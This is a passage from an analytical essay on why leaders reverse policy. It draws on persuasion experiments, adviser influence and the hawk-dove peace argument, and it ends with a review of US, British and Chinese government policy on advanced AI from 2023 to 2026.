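Researchers could also look for two leaders who held opposite beliefs before the same crisis and wanted the same thing after it. Kennedy and Khrushchev might fit, but historians have much better records of what Kennedy believed beforehand.

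The claim that crises amplify leaders' beliefs needs further testing, because a leader who believed in arms control might have achieved just as much without a crisis. Nixon and Brezhnev signed two major arms agreements in 1972, almost ten years after the Cuban missile crisis, so leaders can reach such agreements without a recent nuclear crisis. To find out how much a crisis adds, researchers would have to compare leaders with similar beliefs, some of whom faced a crisis and some of whom did not.

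They would also have to record each leader's beliefs before looking at what the leader did next, because most politicians hold several beliefs about security that support different policies. An observer in September 1983 who knew that Reagan hated nuclear weapons and had faith in an arms race could have predicted either an offer to negotiate or a larger buildup. Recording beliefs is even harder for leaders now in office because, as Bidgood points out, the private records that would show them are still closed.

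## Which officeholders can be persuaded, and which can carry a reversal through

Few leaders face a nuclear crisis, but most receive briefings, reports and visits from lobbyists every week. The effects of these are easier to test, because researchers can choose at random which officials receive them. But even a successful briefing completes only the first of Levy's four stages. A leader who has changed their mind still has to win over colleagues, voters and sometimes a foreign rival, and the leaders who are easiest to persuade are not always good at this.

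### Brazilian mayors

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in Brazil, where voters elect mayors directly and mayors have considerable power over local policy. In the first, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. They also had tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and could give some up to learn what an earlier study of such a programme had found. On average, they gave up tickets worth about $36.

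Officials who saw a study's result moved their own estimate roughly a third of the way towards it. For example, an official who expected a gain of 12 points and then read about a study that found 6 would typically settle on about 10. About a quarter of the officials did not change their estimate. On average, officials gave no extra weight to results that confirmed what they already thought.

The officials trusted large studies more than small ones, but by less than is statistically justified. A study from Colombia had about 11 times as many participants as one from Jamaica. An ideal statistician would therefore have given it about 11 times as much weight relative to prior beliefs, but the officials gave it only 1.8 times as much.

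The second experiment measured what mayors did. In late 2016, 1,818 mayors attended a convention for people about to begin a term. The researchers randomly invited 881 of them to a 45-minute session on studies showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal staff whether their municipality was sending reminders. In the control group, 32% of municipalities were, and attending the session raised that figure by 10 percentage points.

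Only 38% of the invited mayors came, so the invitation itself raised adoption by roughly 4 percentage points. At that rate, the organisers had to invite about 26 mayors for each additional municipality that sent reminders.

The session did not make mayors more likely to offer financial incentives for paying taxes, another common policy. This is some evidence that it worked by convincing them that letters would help, and not just by reminding them that unpaid taxes were a problem. Mayors who could not run for re-election responded much like the others, so the hope of winning votes probably doesn't explain the result.

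The researchers deliberately chose an easy policy. Reminder letters are cheap, uncontroversial and simple to send, and mayors already wanted more tax revenue. On Hermann's scale, sending them is at most a programme change.

Most of the mayors also had no record in office to defend, since only 16% were entering a second term. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a briefing can influence new leaders than that it can convert a leader who has spent years defending the opposite policy.

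### Good news and bad news

Someone who wants a government to reverse a policy usually has to tell officials that the policy is failing. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested whether people who work on development programmes respond equally to good and bad news. They recruited 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest worked for aid agencies or did research.

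Participants first estimated how likely various effects of a school meals or cash transfer programme were. The researchers then showed them invented results, randomly made better or worse than each person's estimate, and asked them again. Participants moved their estimates further towards good news than towards bad news, and paid too little attention to how precise the results were.

These biases are modest for one study but persist as evidence accumulates. Vivalt and Coville calculated what a typical participant would believe after reading six studies of a cash transfer programme. The participant would expect the programme to raise school enrolment by 4.5 percentage points, while an unbiased reader with the same starting beliefs would expect 4.1. The participant would also be too confident, with a range of plausible effects about a third narrower than it should be.

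The policymakers began with higher expectations than the researchers did and were more certain of them, although they said they knew less about the programmes. But the two groups did not differ clearly in how they responded to new evidence. Vivalt and Coville suggest that the groups started with different beliefs because they had seen different evidence in the past.

If heads of government also discount bad news, an advocate might do better to show that an alternative works than that the present policy has failed. This is uncertain, because Hjort and colleagues looked for the same bias among Brazilian officials and did not find it. Neither experiment covered policies that participants had started themselves, where bad news should be hardest to accept.

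### Lobbyists in two state legislatures

Officials may be more suspicious of evidence from someone who wants something from them. For *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023), Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer worked with three lobbyists in two American state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. In each of four experiments, a lobbyist gave randomly chosen legislators factual information about pending bills or budget items. The researchers then counted how often legislators publicly supported the measures.

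| Experiment | Sign of support | Without the information | With the lobbyist's information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Veterans' bills | Co-sponsoring a bill | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| 2. Education funding | A tweet | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| 3. Education funding, a year later | A tweet | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| 4. Student aid | A tweet | 0% | 0% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. In the last three experiments the lobbyists sent emails, which legislators may not have read. But in the first, the lobbyist was a disabled veteran who was well connected in the legislature, and he met 22 of the 24 legislators on his list in person.

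The first experiment also tested whether the source of the information mattered. A member of the legislature's own staff gave the same information to a different random group of legislators, who co-sponsored the bills 26.7% of the time. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust a nonpartisan colleague more than a lobbyist. But two popular bills had by chance come up more often in the staff member's briefings. After the researchers allowed for this, his apparent effect fell from about 10 points to 4, with a standard error of 3.1, so it could easily be due to chance. An experiment with the same staff member a year earlier found a clearer effect, so the conclusion is still plausible, though not secure.

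The experiments came late in the legislative process, when the content of the bills was largely settled. Lobbyists may have more influence over what goes into a bill, and they may also do better in private. In another experiment that Camp and colleagues describe, lobbyists won more public support from legislators for an education budget item when they took a legislator's aide to dinner, but not when they met the aide at the capitol.

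### From mayors to heads of government

Heads of government work under very different conditions. Researchers had tested reminder letters in randomised trials, but nobody can run such a trial on leaving an alliance. The letters also put no one's career at risk, whereas a prime minister who abandons a war may have to admit that people died for a mistake. Anyone briefing a president competes with the officials who run the existing policy.

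The Brazilian result is therefore probably close to the most that one briefing could achieve. Those 45 minutes of good evidence raised adoption of a cheap and popular policy by 10 percentage points, and would presumably do much less for a reversal in security policy. An advocate might still accept much worse odds with a head of government, because one success could matter more than hundreds of municipal policies.

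Large recent experiments on persuasion by AI systems have tested members of the public, so they don't directly answer the question either. Political elites and ordinary people tend to respond similarly in survey experiments, which is some reason to think the results apply to officeholders. But giving a different answer after talking to a chatbot doesn't expose a minister to punishment by colleagues or voters, as reversing a policy could.

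Central bankers are a closer comparison, since they are experts who make decisions with large consequences. Laarits, Matthies and colleagues (2026), in *Policy by Committee*, studied more than forty years of meetings of the committee that sets American interest rates. They found that members had persistent beliefs about how the economy works, which led them to interpret the same data differently. As new data came in, the committee gave more weight to the members whose beliefs best fitted the data. A government could similarly change course by listening to different people, even if none of them had changed their minds.

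### Persuading a leader through advisers

Political scientists have recently measured how much it matters which advisers a president hears. They collected records of 2,685 meetings between 1947 and 1988 in which American presidents discussed foreign policy. The records contain remarks by 1,134 people, from secretaries of state to mid-level officials.

The researchers needed a measure of each participant's hawkishness that did not depend on what that person had recommended in the meetings. They used surveys of other American officials and experts on military force to work out how hawkishness varied with characteristics such as party, education and combat experience. They then estimated each participant's hawkishness from biographical details.

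Presidents used these meetings to consult as well as to announce decisions. In a sample of 258 meetings, about a third of the presidents' remarks asked for information or advice, and participants disagreed with one another in 64% of them. Hawks talked more than doves about threats and violence and less about diplomacy and the other side's interests. They were also much more likely to recommend using force or pressuring an adversary.

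The meetings produced 950 decisions about adversaries, of which 702 were hostile and 248 cooperative. When hawkish advisers did more of the talking, presidents made more hostile decisions. The expected number of hostile decisions was more than three times as high with the most hawkish group of advisers as with the most dovish. The president's own hawkishness had no consistent effect, although eight presidents are too few to settle that question.

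The tripling comes from replacing every adviser, and an advocate can rarely hope for more than one new adviser. Suppose six advisers speak equally often and an extreme hawk replaces one extreme dove. The group's average then moves by a sixth of the full range. In the type of model the researchers used, that would raise the expected number of hostile decisions by about 20% (the sixth root of three is about 1.2). Most replacements would have a smaller effect, because few advisers are at either extreme.

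Hawkishness varied far more within each administration than between administrations, which suggests that the advisers' apparent influence doesn't just reflect presidents choosing people who agreed with them. The result could also arise if presidents invited hawks when they were already planning something hostile, so the researchers allowed for the topics of each meeting. In a separate test, they looked only at the most senior national security officials, whatever meetings they attended, and the United States still became involved in more military disputes in months when those officials were more hawkish. This makes it less likely that the invitations explain the result, but randomly assigning advisers would give more convincing evidence.

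The records also don't show whether advisers changed presidents' minds or supplied opinions on subjects the presidents had not thought about. Supplying an opinion is probably easier. A president with no firm view on a technical question may adopt an adviser's, much as Gorbachev adopted ideas about security from specialists.

Changing an adviser can therefore be an alternative to changing the leader. Shultz gave Reagan a way to talk to Moscow, and Peres brought Rabin the secret talks with the PLO, but either leader could have refused. When Vice President Hubert Humphrey opposed escalation in Vietnam in 1965, Lyndon Johnson shut him out of the discussions. Advisers who have changed their minds may have to choose between arguing for the new view and keeping access to the president.

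Advisers may also keep quiet to protect their careers. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 American foreign policy professionals about China and surveyed nearly 500. They found more varied opinions than the idea of a rigid Washington consensus suggests, yet many participants described groupthink or "hawkflation", and about a quarter of those surveyed reported professional pressure. Some officials may therefore already agree with an advocate in private but lack a safe way to say so, a problem that more evidence will not solve.

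Advisers probably have less influence in a dictatorship, where disagreeing with the leader can be dangerous. Anwar Sadat kept pursuing peace with Israel even though more than one of his foreign ministers resigned during the process.

### Why voters trust a hawk who makes peace

A leader who wants to reverse a policy may need the public's support. Voters don't see secret intelligence, so they judge a proposal for peace partly by who makes it. A dove might propose peace whatever the rival was doing, but a hawk would usually do so only with good reason.

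The table uses invented numbers to show how this works. In this example, conditions favour peace half the time, and leaders can see the conditions but voters cannot.

| | Dove | Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of proposing peace when conditions are good | 100% | 50% |
| Chance of proposing peace when conditions are bad | 60% | 5% |
| Chance that conditions are good, if the leader proposes peace | 63% | 91% |

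If voters will accept a proposal only when they are at least 75% sure that conditions are good, they will support the hawk's proposal and reject the dove's. But the hawk will have passed up half of the good opportunities. Voters trust hawks because hawks are reluctant to make such proposals, and that reluctance also makes hawks hard to persuade.

Earlier evidence on this idea was mixed, so Mattes and Weeks (2019) tested it with a series of survey experiments in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*. They found that hawks face less resistance at home than doves when they start a rapprochement, probably because voters have more confidence in the policy when a hawk proposes it and come to see the hawk as more moderate. A dove who makes the same proposal only confirms a reputation for being soft.

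Opinion polls from the Cold War fit this pattern. Goldfien notes that public approval of Jimmy Carter's Soviet policy fell while he sought cooperation, but approval of Reagan's rose when he did the same. The comparison is unfair, since Carter faced the invasion of Afghanistan and Reagan had Gorbachev to negotiate with. Experiments can avoid this problem by varying only the leader's reputation.

Public trust doesn't guarantee an agreement. During Donald Trump's first term, Good Authority considered whether his reputation as a hawk might help him make peace with North Korea. He met Kim Jong Un three times in 2018 and 2019, but they never agreed on the terms of disarmament.

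A hawk's reputation can also do harm abroad. In 2021, researchers asked more than 4,500 American adults to imagine that Russia and the United States were competing in the Arctic in 2027. Everyone read that Russia's president was closing military bases there and wanted to find common ground. In some versions he had a reputation for preferring military solutions, and in others for preferring diplomacy. The participants then said whether the United States should close some of its own bases.

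In the scenario where the United States was stronger in the Arctic and Russia closed one of seven bases, 46% of Americans wanted to respond in kind if the Russian leader was a dove, and 30% if he was a hawk. They thought the dove was more sincere. The researchers had expected a larger concession to narrow this gap, but it was not significantly smaller when Russia closed five bases.

In another version of the story, Russia had nine bases to America's seven. When Russia closed only one, fewer than one in five people wanted to reciprocate, and the Russian leader's reputation made almost no difference. People were much more willing to reciprocate when Russia closed seven, which left the United States stronger. So people may not support an agreement that would leave their own country weaker, even if the other side is trustworthy.

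### Democratic hawks and autocratic doves

Most research on the hawk's advantage is about democracies, but most rivalries involve at least one leader who doesn't face meaningful elections. Goldfien argues that the advantage reverses for such leaders. A leader needs to be willing to make peace and able to deliver it. Doves are more willing, while hawks have more credibility with the public. That credibility can decide whether a policy survives in a democracy, but a dictator can largely do without it, so the dove's willingness matters more.

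The table of invented numbers shows the same thing. Without voters who can reject a proposal, the dove takes every good opportunity for peace and the hawk takes only half. But the dove also makes many proposals when conditions are bad, and no voters can stop those.

Goldfien expects foreign governments to prefer negotiating with a hawk in a democracy, because a hawk can get an agreement accepted at home. In a dictatorship, they should prefer a dove, who is more likely to mean what he says and doesn't need to convince the public. The most promising pair is therefore a democratic hawk and an autocratic dove.

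Many dictators have to satisfy a politburo, a party or a group of generals, but Goldfien thinks this doesn't restore the hawk's advantage. Voters trust a hawk because the leader knows things they don't. Senior officials in a dictatorship usually know a lot about foreign affairs, and the leader may depend on them for information, so they can judge for themselves whether conditions favour peace.

This part of the argument is plausible but incomplete. Well-informed colleagues may still suspect that a dove will concede too much, because they disagree with him about what is worth defending. They can also try to overthrow him instead of just voting against him, as the men behind the attempted coup against Gorbachev did in 1991.

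The end of the Cold War is one of Goldfien's two cases. Reagan had a hawk's credibility, while Gorbachev could replace hard-liners without worrying about an election. There is some evidence that Gorbachev saw the value of negotiating with a hawk. Richard Nixon visited him in July 1986 and encouraged him to deal with Reagan instead of waiting for a softer successor. After Reagan died in 2004, Gorbachev wrote that Reagan's most important quality was that he "had the trust of the American people". Nixon's visit is the better evidence, because people tend to be generous in tributes, but it mainly shows what Nixon thought.

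### Begin and Sadat

Egypt and Israel had been enemies since 1948. Gamal Abdel Nasser, who led Egypt for much of that time, was a hawk. He died of a heart attack in 1970, and his vice president, Anwar Sadat, succeeded him. Because illness caused the change of leader, a selection effect is unlikely. Sadat came from the same regime, so a dataset that tracks leaders' support bases would probably not count his succession as a change in support base, just as it doesn't count Gorbachev's.

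There were early signs that Sadat differed from Nasser. After Nasser's death, an American diplomat who had escorted Sadat around the United States in the 1960s reported that the two men thought differently. At Nasser's funeral, Sadat told the American representative that he wanted peace and would go to any lengths for it. A few months later, he surprised two American diplomats with a detailed plan for an agreement with Israel that would reopen the Suez Canal.

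Sadat nevertheless attacked Israel in October 1973. Goldfien still counts him as a dove because he sought negotiations before and after the war. Egypt's early successes weakened Israel's belief that it was invincible, which may have made Israel more willing to compromise. A reader who emphasises circumstances could credit the later peace more to the war than to Sadat's beliefs.

In May 1977 Israelis elected Menachem Begin, who had once led the Irgun, an underground paramilitary group. *Time* magazine called him a "superhawk". That September, Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, sent his deputy prime minister to a secret meeting in Morocco with Begin's foreign minister, Moshe Dayan. In November Sadat flew to Jerusalem and spoke to Israel's parliament. He and Begin reached the Camp David accords in September 1978 and signed a peace treaty six months later. Israel gave back the Sinai Peninsula, which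 it had captured in 1967, and Egypt established normal relations with Israel.

Begin's reputation helped him persuade Israelis to accept this. Many of them reasoned that if even he thought the concessions were necessary, there could be no better choice. Shortly before parliament voted on the accords, 75% of the public supported them. Some of this support was due to Sadat, whose visit had convinced many Israelis that he was sincere about peace, which made it easier for a hawk like Begin to compromise.

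Sadat seems to have understood that he needed a partner like Begin. In 1975, when Rabin was prime minister, Sadat complained to the American ambassador that Israel had no leader who could guide the public. According to Henry Kissinger, Sadat believed that a strong Israeli leader, not an affable one, would make peace. He worried less about the public in Egypt, where security men broke up student demonstrations against his trip to Jerusalem.

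Begin made peace with Egypt without becoming a dove. Sadat was willing to make a separate agreement that did little for the Palestinians, so Begin could give up Sinai and keep the West Bank, which mattered far more to his ideology. In Aronoff's terms, the treaty did not threaten his main goal. Israel's policy towards Egypt changed completely, but Begin may have needed to change few of his beliefs. An advocate trying to persuade a hawk may likewise do better with a proposal that leaves the hawk's most important commitments alone.

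Sadat didn't have to worry about elections, but he was still vulnerable to his opponents. In October 1981, Islamist soldiers who opposed his peace with Israel, among other things, murdered him at a military parade. The treaty survived, partly because his successor, Hosni Mubarak, kept to it.

### What two successes leave open

Goldfien chose two cases in which the same pair of leader types made peace, under conditions that differed in many ways. Egypt and Israel were neighbours with a territorial dispute, while the United States and the Soviet Union were far apart and had no such dispute. Sadat ruled alone, but Gorbachev had to work with a Politburo. These conditions are therefore less likely to explain why both pairs made peace.

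But both cases are successes, and neither includes a democratic dove or an autocratic hawk. They can show how a particular pair of leaders made peace, but not whether that kind of pair does so more often than others. Goldfien recognises this and suggests that researchers compare how often each type of leader attempts and achieves a rapprochement across all rivalries.

Other well-known cases fit his argument less well. Willy Brandt, a dove in a democracy, improved West Germany's relations with Eastern Europe in the early 1970s. When Nixon went to China, he met Mao Zedong, who was not a dove. Goldfien claims only that some pairs are more likely to succeed, so a few exceptions don't refute him, but they show why two favourable examples are not enough.

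It can also be hard to tell who is a hawk. Goldfien assumes that leaders' real preferences usually match their reputations. Reagan, a hawk who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, is a partial exception. A leader like this has some of a dove's willingness, so he may be easier to persuade than he looks, and his credibility as a hawk may let him get the result accepted. To find such a leader, an advocate would have to look beyond public positions to private conversations, early writings and choices of advisers.

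Historical cases can also exaggerate how useful hawks are. Hawks who never consider peace leave no negotiations to study, and doves may negotiate only when they expect a good response. Even if a hawk who seeks peace is more likely to succeed than a dove, hawks may try so rarely that democracies still make more peace agreements under doves.

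## How government policy on advanced AI has shifted since 2023

Before 2023, governments had hardly any policy on the most powerful AI systems, so they have had little to reverse since. The record is still a useful test of the three explanations, because Britain and the United States have each changed leaders and also changed course under a sitting leader, while China has had the same leader throughout.

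The private records are closed, so most evidence about what leaders believe comes from speeches and anonymous officials. In Washington in the autumn of 2026, what leaders said about AI, what they asked companies to do voluntarily, and what they required by law moved in different directions, so it helps to consider them separately.

### Rishi Sunak's turn to AI safety

In March 2023, five months after Sunak became British prime minister, his government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new laws for the time being. In May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and they issued a joint statement that mentioned existential threats. In June he announced a summit on AI safety. By early November he had founded an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models and persuaded more than two dozen other governments, including those of the United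 States and China, to sign a declaration at Bletchley Park on the risks of AI.

Sunak appears to have changed his mind, since his position shifted within months and he heard from experts in between. He had made his career in finance and at the Treasury, so he had few earlier positions on AI safety to defend, much like Gorbachev on security.

But Sunak's policy changed less than his speeches did. When he announced the institute, he said Britain would not rush to regulate. No British law required companies to let the institute test their models. On Hermann's scale this was a programme change, because he added a new instrument but kept his aim of making Britain attractive to AI companies.

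Circumstances also explain part of the change. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that March, and prominent researchers warned that spring that AI could cause human extinction. Joe Biden responded too, signing an order on AI two days before the summit began. Almost any British prime minister would probably have had to act on AI that year, though Sunak's own interest may explain why Britain hosted a summit and paid for a testing institute. After leaving office, he took advisory roles at Anthropic and Microsoft, which suggests that his interest was real, though he also had other incentives to take them.

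### New governments and the safety institutes

Both countries soon had a new leader from a different party. Labour won Britain's election in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but its government published no bill in its first year. The government kept Sunak's institute, which went on testing models. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks rather than bias and freedom of speech. This small change fits the statistics on democracies, where a new support base usually changes foreign policy only a little.

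The change was much sharper in Washington. Biden's order of October 2023 had required companies training the largest models to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump repealed many of Biden's AI guardrails within hours of returning to office in January 2025, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). The White House still calls Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful" in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

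Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order on AI shows the effect of a change in leaders more clearly than any other shift since 2023. The Republican platform had promised the repeal in July 2024. Kamala Harris, who lost to Trump, had announced the US AI Safety Institute, so she would very probably have kept the order. Voters' views on AI are unlikely to have caused the change of president, because few Americans based their vote on the issue.

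Trump's government, however, kept the American institute, which is part of the Commerce Department, and in June 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under Biden, the institute had signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the department announced agreements in 2026 to test leading companies' models through CAISI before release. Trump therefore removed the binding part of Biden's policy but kept much of the voluntary part. Voluntary testing may appeal even to officials who dislike regulation, since they can learn what a model can do without imposing a duty on anyone.

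### An order that Trump refused and then signed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find security flaws in much of the world's software, and released it only to a small group of partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then the Federal Reserve chair, called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street's chief executives. Officials drafted an executive order on giving the government early access to such models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both favoured the plan.

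Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May. That morning David Sacks, who had stepped down as his AI adviser in late March, called him. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, Sacks worried that a voluntary review could become a licensing system and give China the lead. Fortune names Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg as leaders of the same push against the order. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already flying in. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

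Twelve days later he signed a similar order. His chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had revived it with Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. They cut the early-access period from 90 days to 30 and changed little else of substance.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the final text of the order in the Federal Register, binds government agencies but not companies. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The order does not assign CAISI a role by name, although CAISI's parent agency takes part in the consultations. A separate clause, already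 in the draft Trump refused, prevents officials from treating these provisions as authority to require licences for new models.

The same president refused to sign the text, then signed a nearly identical version within two weeks. Mythos had been public knowledge for weeks on both dates, so neither turnover nor a new shock can explain the change. The shorter review period probably helped, and so did the aides who argued for it. This fits the research on presidents' meetings, in which decisions varied with the advisers who did the talking. But WIRED relied on unnamed sources, and officials on the winning side of an argument have reason to exaggerate their part in it.

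Trump made a tactical adjustment when he signed the June order, but there is little sign that he changed his mind about AI. In WIRED's account, his aides persuaded him that the government couldn't put off a framework forever, and he signed once he thought enough of the industry would accept 30 days. He used the order's opening lines to repeat his refusal to "stifle" innovation. The government's website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, still describes a race for "global dominance" and lists the order among the ways he is advancing AI. Some coverage, including Cameron's (2026) *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, treated the order as a much larger change.

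It's harder to say how much the shock of Mythos mattered because, as in South Africa in 1989, the danger and the people handling it changed at almost the same time. Sacks, a sceptic of regulation, left his post only days before Anthropic announced Mythos. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* describes how Wiles then ran AI policy for about eight months.

### The warnings of September 2026

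On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly agreed. The next day Trump attributed such warnings to "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He said that "whoever wins with AI wins" and accepted that some regulation might be necessary, but proposed none.

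Circumstances do not seem to decide policy, since they did not change Trump's position even then. Rival companies wanted a slowdown. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted "some safety measures", and the leading House Democrat, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted to slow development. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) described Trump's government and its allies as "lonely" in opposing ground rules. Trump again argued, as in May, that the United States had to stay ahead of China. Like a president who trusts in deterrence during a nuclear crisis, he could treat news of a more powerful technology as a reason to build it first.

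Trump's government was more flexible than his public statements suggested. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that, in the week of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. That same week Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September, hours before he met Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". The next day the White House announced a channel for discussing AI's risks and benefits, with a further exchange planned for November, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

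By accepting the mild domestic measure in the June order, Trump had made this diplomatic step easier, even though he went on rejecting guardrails in public. WIRED reported at the time of the order that Bessent's plans to explore a similar framework with China had been on hold until the administration settled its policy at home.

With the talks, Trump's government returned to a method that Biden's had tried in May 2024, when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss the risks of AI. China's commerce ministry nevertheless described the new talks as the two countries' first dialogue on AI.

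On 29 September the White House unveiled a voluntary accord, signed by the leaders of six large technology companies, and an executive order on the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the unveiling. Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), days after his government had opened a channel for discussing it.

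### China's position under the same leader

China's policy has not changed much since 2023, and a change of leader cannot explain any shift because Xi has led the country since 2012. At the September summit he said that AI's development should always remain "under human control", and The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) contrasted his openness to limits with Trump's resistance.

Roytburg observed that Xi's words closely matched what speakers had told the United Nations Security Council the day before. A Chinese government committee had already used almost the same phrase in its ethical norms for AI in September 2021, and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the idea in October 2023. China signed the Bletchley declaration two weeks later.

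China has added new policy instruments, but these are programme changes at most. Since August 2023 it has had binding rules for public chatbots, though these mostly govern what the chatbots may tell people. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

Xi's statements are weak evidence of his beliefs, because China gains from sounding responsible. One of his main requests in September was for the United States to loosen its controls on advanced chips, and he gives up very little by calling for human control. China's government had used this language for years before the agreements of 2026, so its stated position can't explain why the talks resumed when they did. A change in Washington or the arrival of more dangerous models is a more likely explanation.

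### Guardrails in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for their third summit of the year and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not how to define it. Two months earlier he had wanted AI left alone. The agreement may not mean he had changed his mind, because at the same talks he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

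The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). In November 2024 Biden and Xi had already agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Trump disagreed about most of AI policy, so their similar agreements with Xi are some evidence that circumstances push different leaders the same way.

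Binding American policy became more confrontational just before the meeting, when, as BigGo Finance reported, the United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) counts chips and export controls among the large remaining disputes.

### The midterms and the president's advisers

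On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress. The result gives the president's opponents power over spending, investigations and nominations (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*), but it is not turnover, because he remains in office. Democrats plan many bills on AI systems and data centres once they take control in January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). The Republican Congress had mostly promoted AI and declined to restrict it.

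Trump can veto any of these bills, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026) thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and 261 representatives (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*). Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so Democrats would still need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Some Republicans might join them, because Trump's supporters are divided. In May, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's movement had urged him to make testing of advanced models compulsory.

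Hashim doesn't think AI decided most people's votes, although voters passed more than 30 ballot measures restricting data centres. Voters' views on AI should therefore have had a fairly small effect on who was elected, and what Congress does in 2027 will be reasonable evidence of how much a new majority can change.

Trump's advisers changed too. In October he created a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Bessent as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Three days after the midterms he announced that Wiles would move to a different role (Phillips, 2026, *Susie Wiles, first female White House chief of staff, to leave role*). Stephen Miller replaced her. By 20 November Cairncross was leaving as well, reportedly because Miller thought he lacked the credentials. His acting replacement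 was Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*).

WIRED credits three officials with reviving the June order, and only Bessent is still in the same job. The government's interest in testing may now weaken if those advisers were the main reason for it. If that interest continues under Miller and Clayton, the danger from new models probably mattered more than which advisers Trump had. But job titles are an imperfect guide to influence over Trump, since Sacks stopped the first version of the order by telephone after leaving his post.

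### Which shifts were reversals

The table sorts the main shifts by what each government did. The routes are judgements, and better evidence from private records could change several of them.

| Shift | Form | Likeliest route | Reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunak takes up AI safety, 2023 | Words and voluntary testing | Conversion, in part | No |
| Trump repeals Biden's order, January 2025 | Removal of binding rules | Turnover | In part |
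| Both countries rename their safety institutes, 2025 | Voluntary testing continues | Turnover | No |
| Trump signs the early-access order, June 2026 | Voluntary for companies | Tactical adjustment | No |
| Trump's government opens a channel with China, September 2026 | Voluntary | Tactical adjustment | No |
| Six company leaders sign the accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Tactical adjustment | No |
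| Trump accepts "guardrails", November 2026 | Words | Unclear | No |
| China founds an AI organisation, July 2026 | Voluntary | Same leader, same stated aim | No |

Only the January 2025 repeal comes close to a reversal. Biden wanted the United States to lead in AI and the government to oversee the companies building it. Trump dropped the second aim, and people who care mainly about oversight could reasonably call that a reversal. But American AI policy as a whole kept its basic direction, because both presidents wanted to stay ahead of China and restricted its access to chips. Biden's oversight was also less than 15 months old, and it required companies to report on their largest models but gave officials no power to stop a release.

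By June 2026 Trump was restoring a weaker version of what he had removed. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, welcomed the new order but complained that the administration had to redo something it had "hastily dismantled". A compulsory testing system would go much further, because Trump would then have reversed his own policy. He has been back in office for a little under two years. Gorbachev had led the Soviet Union for about that long at the end of 1986, and he made his clearest reversals after that.

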